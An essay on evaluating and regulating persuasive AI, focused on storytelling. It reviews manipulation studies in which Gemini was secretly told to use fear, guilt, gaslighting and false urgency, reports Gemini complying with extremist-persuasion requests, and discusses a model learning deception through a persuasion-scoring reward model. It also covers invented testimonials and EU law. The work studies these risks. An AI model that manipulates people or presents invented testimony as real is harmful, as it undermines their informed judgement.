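Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The threshold covers any method of persuasion, so it applies to stories as well as facts. But it gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial or how long it must last. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

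*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to favour one side too. In half of the chats, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

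The AI judge looked for eight techniques in the policy chats: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Storytelling isn't one of them, so the judge had no way to record it. If Gemini had told Ruth's story to frighten a driver, the judge would have counted an appeal to fear, but it would have counted nothing if the story used none of the eight techniques.

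Akbulut and colleagues also measured outcomes, which any technique could affect. They recorded whether people's views grew stronger or crossed the midpoint of the scale, and whether people would act on them. Depending on the topic, acting meant signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of a bonus payment. They measured all of this in the same session as the chat.

In the policy studies, the judge found at least one of the eight techniques in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on people. Counting the stories in a model's replies could be just as poor a guide to how persuasive those replies are.

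The most story-like material may have been in the control group. In the health studies, the control group's cards contained invented reviews of supplements by members of focus groups, similar to Justin's account of the restaurant with the stale fish. These cards were unusually persuasive, and Gemini had less of an advantage over them than it had over the cards in the other studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards. The topics also differed in many other ways, and participants found Gemini repetitive and less helpful on health. But if personal reviews did make the cards more persuasive, the health studies compared Gemini with something close to a story.

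Google still tests for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on it, with sections on testing by outsiders and on elicitation (trying to bring out a model's full ability).

### OpenAI and outside testers

OpenAI's counterpart to Google's framework, the Preparedness Framework, originally included persuasion among its tracked categories, the risks that OpenAI commits to measuring in its most capable models. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures limit what models and users do, but they don't measure how persuasive a model is. OpenAI can still test for persuasiveness, but its framework no longer calls for it.

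Outside researchers have tested whether models will argue for harmful things such as radicalisation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This kind of test measures what a model will attempt, not whether anyone would believe the result. It could easily include requests for stories, which would be useful because a model that refuses to argue for an extremist group might still write a sympathetic story about one of its members.

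The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much more work on actual effects. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) refers to dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. AISI researchers also helped run the experiment with eight instructions, including one to tell stories. Large tests of story-based persuasion are therefore feasible, and the question is whether developers need them.

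### Stories on request

One reason to test stories separately is that a model's default behaviour may understate its capability. If training has made stories rare in advice and arguments, a model given only a goal will mostly argue, and the test will measure how persuasive its arguments are. Google's instruction not to invent misinformation may have discouraged stories further, because a model could treat made-up anecdotes as misinformation.

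Google's manipulation threshold concerns misuse, and someone who wants to misuse a model can ask it for stories. Google's framework already provides for giving models extra computing power, supporting software and other aids during tests, so that the results reflect what people could build with the models. An instruction to tell a story is one of the easiest aids to add. Leaving it out would be hard to justify if there were good evidence that it made a model more persuasive.

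### What fact-checkers can't grade

Fact-checking, the usual safeguard against misleading persuasion, doesn't work on fiction. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each conversation's accuracy as the share of its checkable claims that were accurate. A conversation with no such claims has no share to calculate, so they left it out of the accuracy analysis but kept it in the analysis of persuasion. An invented story with no checkable claims could therefore make a model look more persuasive without making it look less accurate.

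The 668,823 messages yielded 466,769 extracted claims, so at least 202,054 messages (30%) had none. Many of these messages will have been part of conversations with claims elsewhere. The exclusion probably affected deep canvassing more than storytelling, because models averaged at least two claims per conversation with the storytelling instruction but sometimes fewer than one with deep canvassing.

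Fact-checking can miss a story's misleading effect even when the chatbot includes a few facts. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver Ruth's story and adds, correctly, that a car at 20 stops in about half the distance it needs at 30. If the fact-checker extracts only that claim, the conversation scores 100%, but the driver may still come away believing that cars hit children on his street every month.

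Testers could grade the accuracy of what people believe after talking with the model, instead of what the model wrote. For example, they could ask drivers before and after the conversation how many children are hurt on residential streets each year, and check whether their estimates move towards the true figure. The same method would catch arguments that mislead people with accurate but selective facts, so stories might not need a separate accuracy test.

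### One rating, right after the chat

Most persuasion studies record one outcome after one conversation. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, object that a conversation can change one outcome without changing others. People may find an argument compelling but keep their old opinion, or say it influenced them but not act on it.

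This objection matters more for stories than for arguments. In research on stories by people, their advantage over other messages is clearer for intentions than for beliefs, and it may be larger a day later because of memory. A test that measures only opinions right after the chat therefore evaluates stories where they are probably weakest. The petition experiment found a similar gap between opinions and signatures for other methods.

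Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians each talk to a chatbot about one topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. After every conversation, participants rated how strongly they held their original view, how much it had changed and how human the chatbot seemed. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity. Their convictions stayed fairly stable.

This is a more realistic picture of how people use chatbots, but every participant talked to one, so the study has no comparison group to show what the conversations themselves changed. People can also be influenced without noticing, as some participants were in the experiment on hypothetical companies.

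### When a model can use any method

Opponents of separate tests can reply that a test of outcomes can measure how persuasive a model is without identifying how it persuades. If stories work best and the model is free to tell them, their effect will show up in the results. The only large experiment with a storytelling instruction also found no benefit from it. And if stories get their own test, the same reasoning could justify tests for humour, flattery and metaphor. Adding a story condition with 613 people (explained below) to each of Google's nine studies would take 5,517 more participants, over half the original total.

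These are good reasons not to add a story condition to every test. But the argument from free choice assumes that models find the most persuasive method when they can use any, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Models did almost a point worse with the mixed instruction, which let them choose their method, than with the instruction to give facts. Models that are free to choose might also fail to use stories when those would be most persuasive.

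Letting a model choose its own method doesn't always make it less persuasive. In the petition experiment, the AI collected the most signatures when it could combine strategies, although storytelling was not one of the options. A sensible compromise would be to let models use any method in routine tests, after checking at least once that free choice doesn't hide a stronger effect of stories.

### A trial to settle the question

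Such a check would need four groups, with people assigned to them at random. Each person would read one AI-written message. For the speed limit on Mill Lane, the messages could be:

| Condition | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| Story | Ruth's accident, told as a story from beginning to end |
| Argument | Reasons for the lower limit, with no characters or events |
| Mixed | Whatever combination of story and argument the model produces when it can use both |
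| Neutral | A text of the same length on an unrelated subject |

The mixed condition stands in for existing tests, which let the model use any method. If the story persuades better than the mixed message, those tests understate how persuasive models can be. If the mixed message does at least as well on every outcome, separate tests for stories add nothing. If stories persuade less than the mixed message at first but more after a month, developers should prioritize measuring opinions later.

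The three persuasive messages should contain the same facts, unlike the two original texts about Mill Lane. In the story, for example, a police officer could tell Ruth about the stopping distances.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, show one way to check this. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 tried to change people's views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. It used four methods:

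- a general message
- a message tailored to the reader
- a conversation in which it argued directly
- a "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

The researchers converted the AI's texts into embeddings. Texts from the same condition clustered together, so the four methods produced different kinds of text. GPT-4o then summarised the core argument of each text in one sentence. The summaries from different conditions largely overlapped, so the methods had mostly changed the delivery rather than the main argument. Most of the methods moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message.

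Storytelling was not one of the four methods, but the design would suit it. A one-sentence summary is a rough check, because two texts could make the same main argument even if one contained three facts and the other twelve. The trial should also count the claims in every message, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

The trial should also check that the messages meant to be stories actually are. Two people who don't know which condition a message belongs to could mark whether it has a particular character and at least one event with consequences. They should do this and replace any messages that fail before participants see them, because removing participants afterwards for having seen a poor story could make the groups less comparable. The trial also needs several policies and many different stories, so that the result doesn't depend on the quality of one story about Ruth.

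Reading a message without having to reply gives people a fair chance to become absorbed in it. But results for messages may not apply to chats, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with chats before using the results to change developers' tests.

### Four outcomes

The trial should measure opinions immediately and again a month later. Everyone would then read the same rebuttal and rate the policy once more, which would show whether beliefs formed through stories resist rebuttal better than those formed through arguments.

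*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for the rebuttal. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which showed a difference that a test of belief alone would have missed. Arguing against the theory had a large positive effect on these posts, while arguing for it had little effect, even though it had changed what people believed.

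The fourth outcome is behaviour, which the trial could measure by inviting participants to sign a real petition on a separate website, as in the earlier petition experiment. Half of the persuasive messages should support the lower limit and half should oppose it. That would show whether stories work equally well in both directions and keep the trial from collecting hundreds of signatures for one side of a real dispute.

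### How many people it would take

The size of the trial depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, which researchers call 80% power.

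| Difference to detect | Where a difference of this size comes from | People per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | The As-If Machine's advantage over the vignette on satellite security | 54 |
| 0.16 | The delayed advantage of stories over other messages in Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis | 613 |
| 0.092 | The lead of facts over storytelling in the chatbot experiments, if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points | about 1,850 |

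A trial with 54 people per condition would be cheap, but it would usually miss a difference of the size researchers typically find between stories and other messages. With 613 per condition, or 2,452 in total, a result of no difference would also be informative, because its 95% interval would run from about −0.11 to +0.11, which excludes an advantage of 0.16. But the larger trial could still miss a lead as small as the one in the chatbot experiments.

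Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between earlier and later opinions. At a correlation of 0.7, 313 people per condition would be enough, instead of 613.

Dropouts increase the number of people a trial has to recruit. If 60% of participants come back after a month, the trial has to start with about 1,020 per condition to end with 613. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people and only 814 completed all four conversations, although one short follow-up takes much less effort than three more weekly chats.

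The trial also needs a larger sample to compare signature rates. If 20% of people sign after reading the argument, detecting an increase to 25% after the story takes about 1,090 people per condition. With 613 per condition, the trial could reliably detect only an increase to about 27% or more. The researchers should also name one main outcome in advance, because with four outcomes and several comparisons, a result may look significant by chance.

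A trial of 4,000 to 5,000 people would cover most of these needs. That is less than half the number of participants in Google's nine studies, and developers could share the cost, since the question is the same for all of them.

### Debriefing after a month

Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore invented the supplements, investment funds and charities in their studies, and kept participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Afterwards, everyone watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it.

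Debriefing is harder when the trial lasts a month. If researchers explain everything after the first session, later measurements show the combined effect of the message and the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed people at the end of the first session, so the effects they found a month later had survived the debriefing, whatever it told people. If researchers wait instead, participants may spend a month believing something because of an accident that never happened. A late correction may not fully remove that belief, as the experiment with hypothetical companies showed.

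The safest solution is to leave little to correct. Every fact in the messages should be true, the policy should be one on which reasonable people disagree, and participants should know from the start that an AI wrote the messages and that Ruth is invented. The researchers would then need to withhold only that they were comparing stories with arguments. Participants should also be able to skip a story about an injured child.

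Telling participants that the stories are invented and AI-written would probably make the trial less realistic, since an AI label seems to weaken stories. Someone using a chatbot to manipulate people would leave out the label and present an invented accident as real. The trial could therefore underestimate the most dangerous use of stories. Even if it found that openly invented stories persuade no better than arguments, fake testimony still might.

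## Whether story-based persuasion needs its own rules

A chatbot that invents an accident and presents it as real deceives people, and few would defend that. Openly invented stories are harder to judge. Critics can say that a story that persuades by lowering people's resistance bypasses their judgement. Defenders can answer that stories show what a policy would mean in someone's life, and that arguments full of false claims do more damage. EU law has no specific rule for stories, and the rules against fake testimonials mainly protect shoppers, so the clearest gap is false testimony about political questions.

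### Whether a story gets around judgement

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They also follow the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby in distinguishing manipulation that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, from manipulation that counters reason, by stirring feelings that the person notices but that conflict with their considered judgement.

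Ruth's story could do either. One driver might be too absorbed to think of the objection that such accidents are rare on his street. Another might think of it and still believe that 30 is a sensible limit, but sign a petition for 20 because he can't stop picturing the boy. An argument about stopping distances at least gives both drivers reasons they can examine.

Many philosophers also regard manipulation as covert. Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, ask whether it is ethical to use a technique that "must remain hidden in order to be effective". They cite research in which stories lost much of their persuasive effect once the audience noticed the intent to persuade. But Costello and colleagues' fact-based chatbot did about as well when people knew it would try to change their minds. However, participants who wrote stories with the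 As-If Machine also knew the scenario in advance, and many still changed their views. The philosopher Klenk, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be covert, so a story might still be manipulative even if its intent is disclosed.

The case against stories is weakest where it assumes that fewer objections mean worse judgement. A reader who finds nothing wrong with a sound argument hasn't lost anything, and neither has a reader of a story if the objections they didn't raise were bad ones. Stories also lower resistance only slightly on average, and some, like the one about childcare, can increase it. A rule that treated stories as manipulative because they lower resistance would cover many that don't.

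Moving someone isn't manipulative in itself, either. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and fear for a child in the road is relevant to a speed limit. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Poetic Justice* (1995), arguing that citizens and judges need to imagine lives unlike their own to reason well about public questions, and that novels help them do so. A driver can't learn from accident figures what it is like to hit a child. Gregory Currie, in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), is more sceptical about how much people learn from fiction. His doubts matter more when the author is a language model, because readers can't assume that it has lived through anything like what it describes.

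### Accurate stories and misleading ones

Whether a story's events happened is a poor test of whether it informs people. Dahlstrom and Ho point out that a true story about rising sea levels has to be set in the present, while an invented one can show what scientists expect later. A true story can also mislead. In one of their examples, a person refuses a vaccine and develops polio. Every detail may be accurate, but this is a worst case and, like Ruth's accident, it tells readers little about what usually happens.

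Arguments can fail the same test more badly than stories, as they did when Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots made inaccurate claims. El-Sayed and colleagues define misrepresenting information as one of two routes to manipulation, so a confident list of false statistics could be more manipulative than honest fiction.

Even people who agree that a story manipulates may disagree about whether telling it is wrong. Dahlstrom and Ho contrast two ethical theories. A utilitarian asks whether the story does more good than harm, while a follower of Kant rejects any story that restricts people's freedom to decide, however good the result. Dahlstrom and Ho don't choose between them, but they think the type of issue matters, and they borrow two labels from the political scientist Roger Pielke. In "tornado politics", everyone shares a goal, such as staying out of a tornado's path. In "abortion politics",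 people disagree about values, and science can't settle the matter. Persuasion through stories is easier to justify in tornado politics.

The dispute over Mill Lane has elements of both. All the residents want children to be safe, but they disagree about how much delay that is worth. A story that helps them picture an accident is useful for thinking about safety, but one that makes the delay seem not to matter keeps them from deciding for themselves how much delay to accept.

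Refusing to tell stories also has a downside. Studies found no link between childhood vaccines and autism, but scientists presenting this evidence had to compete with parents' accounts of children who developed autism soon after vaccination. Dahlstrom and Ho suggest that it may be unethical for scientists to leave such an effective technique to the other side.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

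Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. The first proposal covered only "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes added manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as harmful effects that nobody intended. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

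For the ban to apply, someone must market or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
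4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Three versions of the campaign for a lower speed limit show how this works. In the first, a publisher sells an AI-written novel about Ruth, labelled as such, whose plot favours the 20 mph limit. In the second, a chatbot tells a driver about an invented but real-sounding mother whose son died on a road like Mill Lane. In the third, a chatbot writes a story in which the driver herself hits a child on the way to collect her daughter. The table applies the interpretation in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which do not bind courts.

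| Condition | Labelled novel | Invented testimonial | Story about the driver's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably not met | Met if the chatbot uses the lie to persuade | Possibly met if it exploits her personal data or fears |
| Distorted behaviour | Hard to show | Possible | Possible |
| Impaired decision | Unlikely, since readers know it is fiction | Likely if she treats it as evidence | Depends on whether she takes it for a forecast |
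| Significant harm | No | Not from supporting a speed limit | Not usually, but severe distress might count |

The Commission describes subliminal techniques partly as ones that influence people without their realizing it. Read alone, that could cover any absorbing novel. In the experiment on hypothetical companies, a description sometimes swayed people who said it hadn't. But most of the Commission's examples are things people can't consciously perceive, such as images flashed too quickly. The Commission also says that courts and regulators should read the bans narrowly, and that lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason.

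The invented mother fits the description of a deceptive technique much better, since the chatbot presents false information to influence the driver. A developer might answer that the model made a mistake. The Commission accepts that incidental falsehoods may fall outside the ban, especially if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards, but it is stricter about sensitive subjects such as health and elections. The ban can also cover deception that nobody planned, for example when a model learned to deceive because this improved its performance in training. That could happen if a reward model scored replies by how far they changed people's minds and false testimony scored well.

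Whether the third story is manipulative depends largely on how the chatbot got its material. The Commission's examples of manipulation include messages that exploit someone's personal data or weaknesses and cause significant harm. It treats influence more leniently if people know about it and freely agree to it. A driver who fills in a form and asks to see what an accident would mean for her has agreed to that influence, unlike one whose chatbot uses what it remembers about her daughter without telling her.

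### Changed decisions and impaired ones

Even if a randomised trial showed that a story changes what people do, that alone wouldn't show that the story impairs their decisions. In the petition experiments, information led many people to sign who otherwise wouldn't have, but nobody would call that manipulation if the information was true.

The Commission says that to make an informed decision, people must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Regulators or developers could check part of this by testing whether people's beliefs are accurate. If a story only makes drivers care more about accident victims, and they still estimate the number of accidents accurately, it is harder to say that the story impaired their judgement.

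Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the target group, but for highly personalised messages they can consider its effect on the particular recipient. This matters for the third story because a scene that leaves most drivers unmoved could devastate someone who has lost a child.

### Politics and the harm threshold

The requirement of significant harm excludes most political stories. The Commission's guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which may combine with wider harm to society. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. A changed opinion about speed limits is not one of the listed harms, even if a lie changed it. A lie that swung a close election would be much more serious, but a regulator would still have to link it to a listed harm.

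A message's subject can matter more than whether it is a story or an argument. If the invented mother claimed to have cured her son's cancer by stopping his treatment, and the chatbot told this story to a parent facing the same choice, the likely harm would be obvious. An argument with invented survival rates could do just as much harm, and the ban would cover it too.

Some covert persuasion is lawful because it is likely to help people. The Commission's examples include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't prohibit a health story just because its purpose was hidden. Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It requires significant harm, but not an impaired ability to decide.

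Developers of general-purpose models who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to assess whether their most capable models pose a risk of harmful manipulation. The code defines this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Like Google's threshold, the definition covers stories without mentioning them. Large numbers of invented testimonials before a referendum could qualify, but a single labelled novel wouldn't. The code requires signatories to manage this risk, but it gives individuals no remedy for a particular false story.

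### Disclosure that an AI is involved

Other parts of the Act require disclosure and have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties. Under Article 50(1), a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. One clear notice at the start is usually enough. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI if someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

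A notice that the speaker is an AI protects people reasonably well from a chatbot that claims to have a son, but it does little about one that describes someone else's son. A driver who knows she is talking to an AI can still believe that the grieving mother in its story exists, since chatbots often report true things about real people. The notice doesn't tell her whether the story is true.

The separate duty to label AI text, in Article 50(4), also doesn't apply to a written story for a single reader. It covers text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and the Commission says a news summary that only the user can see doesn't count. The chatbot notice may not apply to every personalised story either, because the Commission excludes tools that merely complete a user's text. Part of the As-If Machine does that, but its opening scene, which the AI writes from the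 user's answers to a form, looks more like a chatbot's reply.

The political novel is a borderline case. AI-written fantasy novels need no label under Article 50(4), but a self-published AI book on climate change needs one if no competent person has reviewed it. A novel about speed limits is fiction, yet it also expresses opinions on a public question. It needs no visible label if the publisher has a person review the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking. An editor could check the stopping distances in the novel, but Ruth is fictional, so there are no facts about her to check.

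The rules are stricter for realistic video. An evidently fictional film with an AI-generated actor can carry a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. A teleshopping video in which simulated customers praise a product needs an ordinary label, while the same praise in a private chat needs only the notice that the customer is talking to an AI.

### Fake testimonials in consumer law

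Sellers face tougher rules on testimonials. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating or selling testimonials, including AI-written ones, that misrepresent whether the person exists or has used the product. A shop that sold real supplements with invented reviews like those in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment would probably break the rule.

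The rule doesn't apply to the invented mother because she isn't selling anything. A 2018 California law comes closer because it covers elections as well as sales. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence either one. But a bot that clearly discloses what it is doesn't break this law, even if the people in its stories don't exist.

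EU consumer law is also about purchases, and it is easier to break than the AI Act's ban. Regulators don't have to show significant harm, only that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Commission notes that the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. A company that sold baby monitors by telling a true but extremely unusual story about an infant's death might therefore break this law. The law wouldn't apply to a campaign that used an equally unusual story to win support for a speed limit.

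### Leaving the law as it is

One answer is that story-based persuasion needs no new rule. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people should have "no special fear" of these systems. He points out that books full of lies have existed for thousands of years and that societies have developed ways to deal with them. People who hear one side usually hear the other too, and they will stop trusting models that keep misleading them. The evidence that chatbots persuade mainly with facts also reassures him, because opponents can check facts.

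That last reason is much weaker for invented testimony. Nobody can look up the mother whose son died, and journalists and opponents can't rebut a story told in a private chat they never see. A chatbot can also invent a different mother for each driver, while a publisher has to print the same lie for every reader. Trust may not correct this either, since people can't lose faith in a chatbot over a lie they never discover.

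Still, Stafford's position is reasonable for stories in general. In the only large chatbot experiment that included an instruction to tell stories, the instruction did not make the chatbot more persuasive. Lawmakers would have little reason to restrict a form of speech that persuades no better than the alternatives, particularly when health workers and teachers use it every day.

### Banning invented experience presented as real

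A narrower rule would forbid AI systems from presenting invented people or experiences as real to persuade someone. Free expression is the most serious obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and most of the justices agreed that false statements are not unprotected merely because they are false. A broad ban could also cover first-person novels and role-play, which many people want from chatbots.

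Lawmakers could avoid much of this by limiting the rule to stories that users didn't request as fiction and would reasonably take as fact. Anthropic's rules for Claude similarly distinguish sincere assertions from performance. *Alvarez* also allows laws against fraud and other lies that cause specific harm. A ban that applied only to AI companies' own systems would burden individual speakers less than the law in that case did, although courts might still object to a rule about political speech.

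A rule against presenting invented people as real would still allow most useful stories. A health chatbot could begin with "Imagine a woman who put off her screening", or retell a real patient's account with permission. A programme that depends on pretending an imaginary patient exists has a weak claim to protection.

The ban would be harder to enforce when a person tells the lie. A campaigner could ask a model for a short story about a bereaved mother, remove the title and post it as her own experience. The model's developer would have done nothing wrong. A rule that caught the campaigner would have to cover what people say in political debate, where free expression has its strongest protection. The ban is therefore best suited to chatbots that speak directly to the public.

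### Labelling invented stories

Lawmakers could instead require a chatbot to say when a story is invented. This is less restrictive than a ban, though for a chatbot the two rules would have similar effects, since a testimonial that the ban would forbid becomes an honest illustration once it is labeled as invented.

Critics can object that labels may weaken beneficial stories, as research on AI authorship suggests, and so make a vaccination campaign less effective. Labels may also fail to stop harmful stories from persuading people. Green and Brock's readers responded to fiction about as strongly as to fact, and people who learned that a description was irrelevant were still partly influenced by it. The Commission itself warns that people may stop paying attention to notices they see repeatedly.

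The reply is that a label can be worthwhile even if it leaves the story's effect intact, because it tells people what kind of evidence they have. A driver who knows that Ruth is invented can still be moved by her story but has no reason to count her as an accident victim. Dahlstrom and Ho also argue that stories still help people understand when their purpose is open. If a health story works only while people believe that its invented heroine is real, it depends on a false belief.

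The wording of a notice matters more than the number of notices. A reader told "You are talking to an AI" still doesn't know whether the mother in the story exists. A chatbot could say "This is an invented example" when it introduces the story and leave out the banner.

### Limiting personalised political stories

Personalised political messages already face some limits in the EU. According to the Commission, the EU's regulation on political advertising allows online targeting only with data that people have provided themselves and with their explicit consent, and it bans profiling based on especially sensitive data. A campaign that paid to show drivers stories about their own families would have to follow these rules. It is less clear that the rules would apply to a chatbot that wrote such a story during an ordinary conversation.

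A stricter limit on stories could block valuable uses. A teacher might want students to imagine their own lives after a flood or under a proposed pension reform, and a voter might ask what a tax change would mean for her. There is also little evidence that such stories are especially dangerous. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage from tailoring messages, and nobody has compared the As-If Machine's stories with equally personal lists of facts.

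These objections apply more to a general ban than to a limit on campaigns. Lawmakers could let people request stories about themselves but forbid campaigns from building such stories with data that people gave for another purpose. The limit should also cover other kinds of messages, because otherwise a campaign could use the same data to send each driver a list of the dangers on her daughter's route to school.
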